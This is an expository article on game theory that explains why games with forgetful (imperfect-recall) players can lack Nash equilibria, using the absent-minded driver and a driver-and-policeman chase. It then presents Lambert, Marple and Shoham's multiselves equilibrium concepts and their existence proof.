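# Lambert, Marple and Shoham on whether equilibria exist in games with imperfect recall

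## Why can a game with forgetful players have no equilibrium?

Most of game theory, the study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide, assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done since the game began. A smaller literature covers what changes when they forget. The standard kind of equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player wants to depart from alone, can then fail to exist. To address this, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2019) propose four replacements in *On equilibria in games with imperfect recall* and prove that every finite game has at least one equilibrium of each kind.

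Economists use forgetful players to model people with limited memory. The same mathematics applies to an organisation whose members share a goal but cannot talk to each other, because the organisation then behaves like one person who does not know what she just did.

### Trees, memory and strategies

A game tree shows who moves when and what results. In matching pennies, Ann puts a penny under her hand, heads up or tails up, and Bob guesses which. He wins a penny from her if he guesses right and pays her one if he guesses wrong. The tree starts at Ann's decision point and splits into two branches, one for each of her actions. Each branch leads to a decision point for Bob, where it splits again, and the four endpoints show the payoffs. Bob cannot see the coin, so he cannot tell his two decision points apart. They form one information set, and he must do the same thing at both.

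Bob lacks information, but he hasn't forgotten anything. A player has perfect recall if, for each of her information sets, the same sequence of her own information sets and actions leads to every decision point in it. Suppose Ann hides a coin in the left or the right drawer. An hour later, she has time to open only one drawer and can't remember which she used. Her two possible decision points are in the same information set, but different actions of hers led to them, so she has imperfect recall.

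Absentmindedness is a special case of imperfect recall in which a single path through the game tree passes through the same information set more than once. An example is a man who should take one pill a day and cannot remember whether he has taken today's. When he returns to the bottle, he is in the same information set as the first time.

A pure strategy fixes one action for every information set. Ann has four in the drawer game, such as "hide left, look right". With a mixed strategy, she picks one of her pure strategies at random before play. With a behavioural strategy, she fixes probabilities for the actions at each information set and draws afresh at every visit. If she chooses in the morning between "hide left, look left" and "hide right, look right" with equal probability, she uses each drawer half the time and always finds the coin. No behavioural strategy can do that, because if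 she hides the coin in each drawer half the time, she finds it only half the time, however she searches.

The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that this difference disappears with perfect recall. A mixed strategy determines how likely each action is at each information set, given what the player has done so far. Because she remembers her past actions, they are the same at every decision point in the set, so she can use one list of probabilities there. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the probability that the mixed strategy assigned to her actions on that path. Conversely, a player can turn a behavioural strategy into a mixed one by making all her random draws in advance.

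The first half of this argument does not hold in the example of Ann's drawers. She should look left with probability 1 if she hid the coin on the left and 0 if she hid it on the right, but she does not know which case she is in. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state the general result in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*. When players have imperfect recall but are not absentminded, mixed strategies can reproduce every behavioural strategy, but some mixed strategies cannot be reproduced by any behavioural strategy.

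With absentmindedness, mixed strategies also can't always reproduce behavioural ones, because a draw made in advance fixes one action that the player repeats at every visit to the information set. *Imperfect Information Extensive Form Games*, by Leyton-Brown and Wright, uses a textbook game in which a player chooses left or right and, after a left, chooses again without knowing that she has already chosen. She gets 1 for two lefts, 100 for a left followed by a right, and 2 for an immediate right if her opponent replies sensibly. No mixture of pure strategies reaches the 100. A behavioural strategy that goes left with probability 98/198 each time she chooses reaches it about a quarter of the time and gives her about 26 on average.

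A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing her whole strategy while the others keep theirs. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time; in any pair of pure strategies, the loser would gain by switching. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and Kuhn's theorem extends this guarantee to behavioural strategies when players have perfect recall. When players are forgetful, a finite game still has an equilibrium in mixed strategies but may have none in behavioural strategies. Lambert and colleagues consider behavioural strategies the natural kind for such players, and from here on "Nash equilibrium" means one in behavioural strategies unless stated otherwise.

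### The driver and the policeman

Their main example adapts a one-driver puzzle that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. A policeman is trying to catch a driver on a highway with two exits. At each exit she can leave or continue, but she cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether she has already passed one. The policeman, who does not see her choice, waits either at the first exit or on the highway. A camera covers the second exit, so she never gets away there. If she escapes, she receives 1 and he receives −1. If he catches her, both receive 0.

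Both exits belong to one information set, so the driver's behavioural strategy is a single number p, the probability that she continues at whichever exit she faces. Let q be the probability that the policeman waits at the first exit. She passes both exits with probability p², and gets away if he is at the first exit. She leaves at the first exit with probability 1−p, and gets away if he is on the highway. Her expected payoff is therefore

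p²q + (1−p)(1−q),

and his is the negative of hers, which makes the game zero-sum.

For any fixed q above zero, the graph of this payoff against p curves upwards throughout (its second derivative is 2q), so every p strictly between 0 and 1 does worse than the better of the two endpoints. When q = ½, for example, the driver earns 0.5 either by always continuing or by leaving at once. Tossing a fair coin at each exit earns her only 0.375, because a quarter of the time she continues once and then turns off into the camera's view. If q is zero, the payoff is 1−p, and the only best reply is to leave at once.

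So in any equilibrium the driver plays a pure strategy. These are her payoffs when the policeman does the same:

| | Policeman on the highway | Policeman at the first exit |
|---|---|---|
| Driver always continues | 0 | 1 |
| Driver leaves at once | 1 | 0 |

This game works like matching pennies. If she always continues, his only best reply is to wait on the highway. But then she should leave at once, so he should move to the first exit, and then she should continue again. One of them always has a reason to switch, so there is no Nash equilibrium.

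Matching pennies has the same cycle but still has an equilibrium, because its players can randomise between best replies without lowering their payoffs, which the driver cannot do. The usual existence proof requires every average of two best replies to be a best reply too. This fails at q = ½, where p = 0 and p = 1 are both best replies but every value between them is worse. As q rises past ½, her best reply jumps from 0 to 1, skipping p ≈ 0.618, the value that would make the policeman indifferent between his two positions.

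A second calculation confirms that the game has no equilibrium and measures the gap between what the two players can guarantee. Suppose the driver had to commit to p first and the policeman knew it. He would choose the position that was better for him, leaving her with the smaller of p² and 1−p. Her best choice makes the two equal, at p ≈ 0.618, and guarantees her about 0.382. If he had to commit to q first and she knew it, she could get the larger of q and 1−q. His best choice would then be q = ½, which limits her to 0.5.

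In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that a two-player zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium only if these two values agree. If the driver gets v in an equilibrium, the policeman cannot lower her payoff by switching strategies, so her strategy guarantees her at least v. She cannot raise her payoff by switching either, so his strategy holds her to at most v. The same result shows that if neither player can gain more than ε by switching, the values differ by at most 2ε. Here they differ by about 0.118, so whatever strategies the driver and the policeman use, at least one of them can gain about 0.059 or more by switching.

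### Tossing the coin before the journey

The game does have an equilibrium if the players can use mixed strategies. Suppose the driver tosses a fair coin before she gets on the highway. If it lands heads, she will always continue, and otherwise she will leave at the first opportunity. Her payoff is ½q + ½(1−q), which is 0.5 wherever the policeman waits, and no journey ends at the camera. If he also picks his position by a fair toss, neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

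But she has to act on the toss at both exits, so she must remember the result, even though she doesn't need to know which exit she is at. A driver who can keep a slip of paper marked "heads" in the car could also keep one marked "one exit passed", which the rules of the game don't allow. Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed strategies out of their analysis because such strategies amount to a form of memory. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) similarly note in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* that mixed equilibria always exist, but the players may be unable to carry them out.

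The strength of this objection depends on who the forgetful player is. If the player represents a team whose members can meet beforehand and agree on a shared random signal, they can carry out a mixed strategy, and Carminati and colleagues use mixed strategies for that case. Lambert and colleagues also accept that mixed strategies with the traditional concepts may suit a player who has full power to plan ahead. But the objection seems decisive for one person with a bad memory and no way to take notes.

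### Forgetting a single choice is enough

A game can have no equilibrium even without absentmindedness, where a player can visit the same information set twice in one play. In *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (2008), Wichardt gave a counterexample in which a player only forgets her own earlier action. Tewolde and colleagues turned it into a penalty shoot-out. The shooter picks left or right before the whistle, then picks again just before she kicks, having forgotten her first choice. The shot is on target only if the two choices match. The goalkeeper jumps left or right. In their version, the shooter's payoff is 3 for a goal and −1 for a save or a mismatch.

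In any equilibrium neither player can favour a side, for the same reason as in matching pennies. But if the shooter tosses a fair coin at both decisions, her choices differ half the time, so she scores a quarter of the time and earns 0 on average. Against a goalkeeper who jumps each way equally often, she would do better to choose left both times, which scores half the time and earns 1. But if she always shoots left, the goalkeeper will jump left. She can guarantee herself at most 0, while the goalkeeper cannot hold her below 1, so this game too has no Nash equilibrium. As before, a single toss between "left twice" and "right twice" would restore an equilibrium, but she would have to remember the result.

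Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016), in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, found an exact test for whether a Nash equilibrium exists in two-player games of this sort, in which there is no absentmindedness and every loss of information can be traced to a player forgetting her own action. The forgetful game has a Nash equilibrium exactly when the same game with the lost memory restored has one that prescribes the same behaviour in all the situations that the forgetful player confuses. A shooter who remembers her first choice repeats it, choosing left after left and right after right. She therefore behaves differently in two situations that the forgetful shooter cannot tell apart, so the forgetful game has no Nash equilibrium.

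An equilibrium can fail to exist only if the game has at least two players. A lone forgetful player always has a best strategy, because her expected payoff varies continuously with her probabilities, which range over a closed and bounded set. With more players, each still has a best reply to the others' strategies, but there may be no set of strategies that are all best replies to one another.

### Empty threats

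Some games with forgetful players do have a Nash equilibrium, but an implausible one. Nash's condition does not constrain what players would do in parts of the tree that play never reaches, so an equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. Game theorists have two standard ways to exclude such threats. In a sequential equilibrium, each player has beliefs at every information set about which point in the set she has reached, and her strategy must be the best one from there onwards given those beliefs, even at sets that play never reaches. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of Nash equilibria of slightly altered games, in which players must give every action at least some small probability. Play then has some chance of reaching every part of the tree that the players' actions can lead to, so an empty threat lowers the expected payoff of the player who makes it.

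Lambert and colleagues extend the chase to show how both remedies can fail. Before reaching the highway, the driver either surrenders, which gives both players 0, or speeds off. If she speeds off, the policeman can intercept her at once, which causes an accident and gives both −1, or wait until she is on the highway, where the original game begins. In one Nash equilibrium, she surrenders because he would intercept her if she sped off.

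His threat is empty, because he loses 1 for certain if he intercepts, but at most 0.5 on average if he waits and then chooses his position with a fair toss. With perfect recall, either remedy would discard this equilibrium and leave a more sensible one. Here neither leaves any, because both require the two players to respond optimally to each other on the highway, whether or not the driver gets there, and no pair of behavioural strategies achieves that. Allowing for her beliefs about which exit she faces does not help, since her payoff as a function of a new p is still highest only at an end of its range. Small compulsory probabilities do not help either, because they cannot close the gap of 0.118. So the extended chase has a Nash equilibrium that one would want to reject, but no sequential or perfect equilibrium to replace it.

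Imperfect recall can also break the usual relations between equilibrium concepts. With perfect recall, every perfect equilibrium is sequential, and every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, used one-player examples to show that both implications can fail. In one game, the only sequential equilibrium earns the player 3/2 on average, but another strategy would earn her 2, so it is not a Nash equilibrium. Another game has a single perfect equilibrium and no sequential equilibrium. Every perfect equilibrium is still a Nash equilibrium, however.

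Kline's explanation is that players maximise their payoffs over the rest of the game in a sequential equilibrium, but over the whole game in Nash and perfect equilibria. With perfect recall, the two aims agree. When a forgetful player changes her plan for a later information set, she also changes what she would have done on branches she has already left, and a calculation that only looks forward omits those branches. Kline also found that the full ordering returns if players remember everything they observed and forget only their own actions. The shooter has this kind of memory, so the ordering holds in her game, but the game still has no equilibrium. A repair therefore has to deal with existence separately.

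Theorists have drawn different conclusions from this. Hillas and Kvasov (2018) hold that the usual definitions are not the right ones for games without perfect recall, and look for versions that restore the ordering. They allow mixed strategies, for which an equilibrium was already known to exist. Lambert and colleagues keep to behavioural strategies and trace the problem to what counts as a deviation. When the driver reconsiders at an exit, the standard definitions have her change her behaviour at both exits, while their alternative lets her change only her decision at that exit.

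## What may a forgetful player reconsider when she has to choose?

The idea of changing one decision at a time came from a dispute over a one-player puzzle. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who sits in a bar planning her trip home. The first highway exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0, the second leads home and is worth 4, and if she passes both she spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. Like the driver in the chase, she cannot tell the exits apart.

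### A plan that looks wrong on the road

Her plan is again a single number p, the probability that she continues. She ends up at the motel with probability p² and at home with probability p(1−p). Her expected payoff is

p² + 4p(1−p) = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now she is driving and sees an exit. With this plan she comes to the first exit on every journey and to the second on two journeys out of three, so three in every five exits she meets are first exits. She therefore believes with probability 3/5 that this is the first. Suppose she reconsiders p for this exit and any later one. If she is at the first exit, a new p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If she is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1−p), or 4 − 3p. Weighted by her beliefs, that makes

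(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p).

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, while her original plan gives 1.6. So she now wants to exit with a higher probability than she had planned, although her preferences are the same and she has learned nothing new, since she already knew in the bar that she would come to an exit.

Acting on this impulse would leave her worse off, because a plan of p = 1/3 is worth only 1 when she sets out. According to Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, the only plan she would never want to revise in this way is p = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19.

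Piccione and Rubinstein think the puzzle is just as strong if the driver cannot randomise. Her best plan is then to continue at every exit, which is worth 1. When she reaches an exit, she thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving looks worth 2. But if she always leaves at exits, she must be at the first one, where leaving is her worst choice. Planning to leave therefore contradicts the belief that made leaving look better.

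### Who controls the other exit?

The journal published several replies alongside the puzzle. In one of them, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) saw no paradox. They argued that a driver at one exit controls only what she does there. She can expect to reason the same way at the other exit, but she should take that decision as given because she cannot make it from where she is.

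On this view, she keeps p = 2/3 for the other exit and reconsiders only what to do now. If she leaves, she gets 4 with probability 2/5 and otherwise nothing, which averages 8/5. If she continues from the first exit, she gets home with probability 1/3 and reaches the motel with probability 2/3, which averages 2. If she continues from the second exit, she gets 1. Continuing therefore averages (3/5)·2 + (2/5)·1 = 8/5. Any mixture of the two also averages 8/5, so she has no reason to depart from her plan.

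The two numbers agree for a general reason, which Tewolde and colleagues explain. Weighting the payoffs from a one-time change of action by the probability of reaching each decision point, then adding them, gives the slope of the ex ante payoff, the expected payoff computed before the game starts. For the driver that slope is 4 − 6p, so she would rather continue at the present exit when p is below 2/3 and leave when it is above. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that when a lone player follows her best plan, she never gains from such a change by this calculation. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, later gave a counterexample, but only by dropping the assumption that each decision point belongs to exactly one information set.

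The calculation that led to 1/3 assumes that if the driver is now at the second exit, she did not reconsider at the first, although she would have had the same reasons to. Testing a one-time deviation also assumes that she did not deviate earlier. But at p = 2/3 she finds no reason to deviate, so that assumption is consistent with how she would have reasoned at the first exit.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, blamed the model instead. He held that no path should pass through the same information set twice, and replaced the driver with two agents who share her payoffs. Chance decides which agent acts first, neither knows the order, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If both must behave alike, their only equilibrium is to continue with probability 2/3. Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, considered this argument essentially the same as Aumann,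 Hart and Perry's.

The agents do have one option that the driver lacks, since one of them can always leave while the other always continues. Half the time the one who continues acts first and the driver gets home, so this arrangement is worth 2 on average. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, pointed out that no plan in the original problem achieves this. Anyone who uses Gilboa's agents, as Lambert and colleagues do in their existence proof, therefore has to require that agents at the same information set behave alike.

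Other replies set different limits on what a player may reconsider. Halpern let the driver reconsider only at the first exit she meets. She is then certain where she is, and her best p is again 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein found this hard to justify, because a driver who looks at her plan and decides to keep it has no grounds for ruling out that she is at the second exit. Battigalli let a player change both her present action and her plans for any information set that her original strategy would never have reached.

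Piccione and Rubinstein had already described the one-time reading, under the name "modified multiselves", but they did not accept it as the only sensible one. In their response they asked why a driver should treat her present choice as no evidence of what she will do later in identical circumstances. They also imagined a driver who runs a computer program at each exit to find the rational p. After the program gives its answer, she may replace it with one that continues with some fixed probability from then on. If the first program's answer is 2/3, some of these replacements would raise her expected payoff, as calculated at the exit. The only answer that no replacement would improve on is 4/9.

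This driver does control her later decision. But the replacement carries information from one exit to the next, which makes it a kind of memory that the original puzzle does not allow. The example supports the narrower point that what a player can reconsider depends on facts about her that the game tree leaves out.

Wei Dai raises a different objection in a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asking why she should not simply remember or recompute the plan that was best at the bar and carry it out. The one-time test is more complicated than that, and in some problems inferior plans also pass it. If she cannot randomise, no plan passes it here. A driver who always continues would gain by leaving once (2 instead of 1), and one who always leaves would gain by continuing once, since that would take her home.

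This objection is hard to answer for a lone driver. But when a player has an opponent, each player's best plan depends on the other's. In the chase in the previous section, no two plans are best against each other, so the advice to carry out the best plan does not settle what to do.

### How likely is it that this is the first exit?

Whether the driver would keep to 2/3 depends on her beliefs about which exit she is at. Lambert and colleagues adopt the rule that Piccione and Rubinstein used. The probability that a player assigns to a decision point is the probability that play reaches it, divided by the sum of these probabilities over the whole information set. The driver reaches the first exit with probability 1 and the second with probability p, so her beliefs are 1/(1+p) and p/(1+p). This looks like Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, but the denominator exceeds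 1 because one journey can pass both exits. Lambert and colleagues interpret these beliefs as the share of her decisions that she would make at each exit if she repeated the journey many times.

Piccione and Rubinstein also found another rule reasonable. It divides the probability of each complete journey equally among the exits on that journey. At p = 2/3, a third of journeys end at the first exit and the rest reach both, so the probability of being at the first is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so the best plan fails the one-time test.

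Bets give some reason to prefer the frequency rule. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry describe a passenger in a car that turns off at each of two exits with probability ½. At every exit, someone offers the passenger a ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. A passenger who always buys gets an average of 1.5 tickets and $50 in winnings per journey, so the fair price is about $33.33. When offered a ticket, the passenger will value it at that price only by treating the first exit as twice as likely as the second, as the frequency rule prescribes. Under the journey-splitting rule, the probability of the first exit is 3/4 and a ticket seems worth only $31.25, so the passenger would refuse some profitable tickets.

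The passenger's valuation also changes between the start and the first exit, although the car is certain to get there. A ticket is worth only $25 at the start, but it is worth more to a passenger at an exit because she might already be at the second, where its value is higher. For the same reason, the driver can value her prospects at 4/3 in the bar and 8/5 at an exit without inconsistency.

These arguments assume that someone offers the driver a bet at every exit. If the driver were offered only one bet per journey, at an exit picked at random from those the car reaches, the journey-splitting rule would give the right odds. But the driver has to decide at every exit, so repeated offers seem closer to the driver's situation.

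Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, object that "first exit" and "second exit" are not rival possibilities, since anyone who reaches the second has been at the first. They instead list combinations of final destination and time, and have the driver rule out the one in which she has already turned off. This again gives 1/(1+p) as the probability that she is at the first exit. They then let this belief vary with p while she looks for the best p, which is about 0.53. They also argue that only this choice protects her from a series of bets that guarantees a loss.

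As a plan made in the bar, 0.53 is worth about 1.28, compared with 1.33 for p = 2/3. A commenter on Wei Dai's post had obtained the same number years earlier but rejected it because the calculation double-counts the payoff from driving past both exits, which the driver receives only once. That objection seems right. Both sides accept the same formula for the driver's beliefs, so their disagreement is about what she should maximise.

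The choice of rule also matters for the new equilibria. Lambert and colleagues rely on the frequency rule to prove that these equilibria exist, and they leave open whether equilibria always exist under other rules.

### The formal definition

Lambert and colleagues introduce "phantom strategies", which have a separate list of probabilities for each decision point instead of one for each information set. They mostly use phantom strategies that differ from an ordinary strategy at a single point. Let σ be the players' strategies, I an information set, and h a decision point in I. The phantom strategy σ[h/r] uses the probabilities r at h and follows σ everywhere else, including at the other points of I. The player could not carry it out on purpose, because she cannot tell when she is at h.

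She can still use phantom strategies to work out what a one-time deviation is worth:

1. From σ, she calculates her belief μ(h) for each decision point h in I, using the frequency rule.
2. For each h, she calculates her expected payoff from h onwards if she uses r there and everyone, including herself, follows σ afterwards. Call this u(σ[h/r] | h).
3. She averages these payoffs, weighted by her beliefs:

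V(r) = Σ μ(h) · u(σ[h/r] | h), summed over all h in I.

The strategies σ form a multiselves agent equilibrium if no r gives a higher V(r) than the probabilities already in σ. This must hold for every player and every information set that play reaches with positive probability.

V(r) is linear in r because r enters each term only once. For the driver in the chase, a straight line therefore replaces the upward curve that made randomising worse for her. When both ends of the line are equally good, so is every point between them, and she can randomise without doing worse. Linearity also means that checking an equilibrium requires comparing only the available actions, not mixtures of them.

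Tewolde and colleagues call this concept a CDT equilibrium, after causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes. They weight each decision point by the probability of reaching it and skip the division that turns these weights into beliefs. This omission multiplies every comparison within an information set by the same positive number, so the equilibria are the same.

### The driver and the policeman again

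In the chase, the driver continues with probability p and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability q. Suppose she continues now and follows her strategy afterwards. If she is at the first exit, she escapes when she also continues at the second and he is at the first, which has probability pq. If she is at the second exit, she escapes with probability q. Weighted by her beliefs, continuing is worth

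[1/(1+p)]·pq + [p/(1+p)]·q = 2pq/(1+p).

If she leaves now, she escapes only if this is the first exit and he is on the highway, which is worth (1−q)/(1+p). She is willing to randomise when the two are equal:

2pq = 1 − q, so q = 1/(1+2p).

The policeman acts only once, so his side of the problem is an ordinary one. His expected payoff is −p²q − (1−p)(1−q). He is willing to randomise when p² = 1−p, which gives p = 2/(√5+1), or about 0.62. Then 1+2p equals √5, so q = 1/√5, or about 0.45. (In the first presentation of this example in their working paper, Lambert and colleagues print the policeman's payoff with q and 1−q exchanged. The result is unaffected, because p² and 1−p are equal here.)

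So the game has a multiselves agent equilibrium at the value of p that her best reply skipped in the previous section. She can choose that value now because she can be indifferent at one exit when she takes her behaviour at the other as fixed.

The definition also allows a second, stranger equilibrium, in which she always leaves and he always waits at the first exit, so he catches her every time. No one-time deviation helps her, because if she continued once, she would still follow her strategy at the second exit and leave in the camera's view. She would escape every time if she continued at both exits, but that requires two deviations.

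### When the deviation repeats itself

Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an action by what it is evidence for, so it supports a different test. If the driver continues here, that is evidence that she continues whenever she faces the same choice. Tewolde and colleagues therefore define an EDT equilibrium in which a player who considers new probabilities at an information set assumes that she uses them at every visit, past and future. She keeps her behaviour at her other information sets fixed and compares her ex ante payoffs.

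This differs from the reasoning that led the driver in the bar puzzle to 1/3, in which her past behaviour stayed fixed. If her past decisions change as well, she again maximises 4p − 3p², and the answer is 2/3. The causal and evidential tests therefore agree in her case.

The chase has no EDT equilibria. Always continuing now counts as a single deviation, which rules out the equilibrium in which the policeman catches her every time. The other equilibrium fails too, because with q at about 0.45 she would do best to leave at every exit, which earns her about 0.55. Each player has only one information set, so changing behaviour there at every visit changes the whole strategy. The game's EDT equilibria are therefore its Nash equilibria, and it has none.

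Tewolde and colleagues prove that an equilibrium can also fail to exist in an absentminded version of the penalty shoot-out, in which the shooter's two decisions belong to one information set. This game has no EDT equilibrium if the shooter gets less than 3, the value of a goal, when she shoots left and the goalkeeper jumps left. In general, every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium and every EDT equilibrium is a multiselves agent equilibrium, but neither converse is true.

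The causal and evidential tests can give different results only when a player is absentminded, since otherwise she never visits an information set twice and so cannot repeat a deviation. The shooter in the original shoot-out is not absentminded. If she and the goalkeeper toss fair coins at every decision, they are in equilibrium by both tests. Whichever side she picks at one decision, her other choice matches it half the time, so she cannot gain by changing only one of her choices.

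## Why does the new equilibrium always exist, and how hard is it to find?

The chase has a multiselves agent equilibrium, and Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game does. They also prove a stronger result, because the basic concept doesn't restrict what players would do in parts of the game that play never reaches.

### Three stricter concepts

In the extended chase, the driver surrenders because the policeman would intercept her if she sped off. A multiselves agent equilibrium allows this empty threat because it only requires one-time deviations to be unprofitable at information sets that play reaches. If the driver surrenders, play never reaches the policeman's decision to intercept.

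In a multiselves sequential equilibrium, the test applies at every information set. The strategies must be the limit of a sequence of strategies that give every action positive probability, so that the frequency rule determines beliefs at every information set. Along this sequence, the most that any player can gain from a one-time deviation must shrink to zero. *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (Battigalli, 1997) develops the one-player ideas behind this concept. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) proposes an alternative in which a player evaluates her strategy before the game begins and may change her behaviour at several information sets together.

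The definition of a multiselves perfect equilibrium differs from the classical one only in taking a limit of multiselves agent equilibria, instead of Nash equilibria, as the small compulsory probabilities shrink to zero.

Both concepts rule out the policeman's threat, because he loses less by waiting once there is some chance that the driver speeds off. Both also allow the sensible outcome, in which she speeds off, he waits, and they then behave as in the original chase, with p ≈ 0.62 and q ≈ 0.45.

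But even the perfect version allows the strange equilibrium of the original chase, in which she always leaves and he always catches her at the first exit. Suppose she must continue with probability at least η at each exit, and he must wait on the highway with probability at least 3η. If both stay as close as they can to their old strategies, then p = η and q = 1 − 3η. She gains by continuing only if 2pq exceeds 1 − q. Since 2pq is slightly less than 2η and 1 − q is 3η, she still prefers to leave. He still prefers the first exit, and as η shrinks to zero, their strategies approach the strange equilibrium.

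The remaining concept, the multiselves Nash equilibrium, is a multiselves agent equilibrium with an extra condition. When everyone else's strategies are held fixed, a player faces a one-player game, and her strategy must lead to the same play as some multiselves sequential equilibrium of that game. Lambert and colleagues call this definition "somewhat contrived" and put it in an appendix. In a Nash equilibrium, a player judges her whole plan before the game starts, while in the multiselves approach she judges one action at a time during play, and the two ideas do not combine naturally.

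### Splitting the driver into agents

The main theorem is that every finite game has a multiselves perfect equilibrium. To prove it, Lambert and colleagues replace each forgetful player with several agents with nothing to forget, find an equilibrium of the new game, and translate it back to the original game.

Kuhn had already proposed giving each information set its own agent, who receives the player's payoffs. This works for the shooter in the penalty shoot-out, because a different agent makes each of the two choices. It does not help the driver, who has only one information set, so her single agent would be as absentminded as she is.

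Lambert and colleagues sort the decision points in each information set into levels by how many times play has reached the set by that point. For the absent-minded driver, the first exit is at level 1 and the second at level 2. Each information set gets as many agents as it has levels. Before play starts, chance assigns these agents to the levels, with every order equally likely, and no agent learns its level. This extends Gilboa's idea of replacing the driver with two agents. Each agent acts at most once, so the new game, which Lambert and colleagues call the multiselves agent form, has perfect recall.

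In the chase, the driver becomes two agents. Each of them receives these payoffs:

| | Policeman on the highway | Policeman at the first exit |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents continue | 0 | 1 |
| One continues, the other leaves | ½ | 0 |
| Both leave | 1 | 0 |

The ½ arises because the agent who leaves is equally likely to be at the first exit, where the driver gets away, or the second, where the camera catches her.

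Suppose the other agent continues with probability p and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability q. An agent who continues gets pq + ½(1−p)(1−q) on average, and one who leaves gets (1−q)(1−p/2). Continuing is therefore better by

½[2pq − (1−q)].

In the previous section, when the driver considered a one-time deviation, continuing was better by [2pq − (1−q)]/(1+p). The two expressions always have the same sign, so an agent wants to switch exactly when the driver would gain from a one-time deviation.

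This holds in every game. An agent is equally likely to be at any level. To get its gain from switching, the gain at each decision point in the information set is multiplied by the probability that play reaches that point, and the sum of these products is divided by the number of levels. The player's gain is the same sum divided by the expected number of visits. For the driver, the agent's divisor is 2 and the player's is 1+p.

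The comparison assumes that all the agents at an information set use the same probabilities. Such profiles are called symmetric, and they correspond one to one to strategies in the original game. Nash's theorem guarantees that the new game has an equilibrium, but the proof needs a symmetric one, because the driver cannot copy agents at the same information set who behave differently from each other.

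### Finding a symmetric equilibrium

Lambert and colleagues adapt a map from Nash's existence proof. Given any set of strategies, the map computes how much each agent would gain by switching to each action with certainty, counting losses as zero. It then adds each gain to that action's current probability and rescales the totals to sum to one.

For example, suppose both of the driver's agents continue with probability 0.5, and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability 0.6. An agent gets 0.4 by continuing and 0.3 by leaving, so 0.35 on average. Switching to "continue" gains 0.05, and the map raises the probability of continuing to 0.55/1.05, or about 0.52. Both agents change in the same way, because they play alike and so have the same gains. The map therefore always keeps a symmetric profile symmetric.

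By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. A set is convex if it contains every average of its points. The symmetric profiles form a closed, bounded and convex set, so the map leaves at least one of them unchanged.

That profile must be an equilibrium. An agent's current payoff is an average over the actions it uses, so at least one of those actions does no better than the average. If another action did better than the average, the rescaling would lower the first action's probability and so change the profile.

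To obtain a multiselves perfect equilibrium, Lambert and colleagues apply this argument to altered games in which every action must be played with at least some small probability. "For certain" then becomes "with the highest probability allowed", and agents at the same information set face the same minimums. Each altered game has a symmetric equilibrium. The strategies lie in a closed and bounded set, so some subsequence of these equilibria converges as the minimums shrink to zero. The limit, translated back into the original game, is a multiselves perfect equilibrium.

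### Would other beliefs work?

The proof uses the frequency rule to match an agent's gain to the player's. Under the journey-splitting rule, the weights no longer agree. At p = 2/3, for example, the driver in the bar puzzle would want to continue, while her agents would be indifferent. Lambert and colleagues expect that an existence proof for other rules would need a quite different approach.

The bar driver still has an equilibrium under the journey-splitting rule, at p ≈ 0.74. More generally, one might prove existence by applying a fixed-point argument to the player's own beliefs, without using the agents. This seems to require only that beliefs vary continuously with the strategies, which they do under either rule if every action has some minimum probability.

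A more certain drawback of changing the rule is that a lone player's best plan may fail the test. In the bar, p = 0.74 is worth about 1.32, while the best plan, p = 2/3, is worth 1.33. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, avoid this by also changing the decision theory. They pair the frequency rule with causal reasoning, and pair evidential reasoning with a rule that weights each complete journey by its probability alone, however many exits it passes. A lone player's best plan passes the test under either pairing.

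### How the concepts fit together

Lambert and colleagues rank their four equilibrium concepts from strictest to weakest as perfect, sequential, Nash and agent, and show that an equilibrium of one kind is also an equilibrium of every weaker kind. The main theorem therefore guarantees that all four exist. The ranking also restores the kind of ordering that Kline found could break down for the classical concepts.

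None of these implications holds in reverse. For example, suppose a player with perfect recall can stop and receive 1, or go on and then choose between 2 and 0. She plans to stop, but to choose 0 if she ever reaches the second decision. This plan is a multiselves agent equilibrium because she can't gain by changing only one of her choices. If she went on, she would then follow her plan and get 0, and changing her second choice would make no difference because play never reaches it. But the plan is not a Nash equilibrium, since she could get 2 by changing both choices, and so it is not a multiselves Nash equilibrium either, because the two concepts coincide in games with perfect recall.

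With perfect recall, the multiselves sequential and perfect equilibria coincide with their classical counterparts. The basic multiselves equilibrium coincides with Kuhn's agent equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium among agents who each control one information set. This is a weaker concept than Nash equilibrium among the original players.

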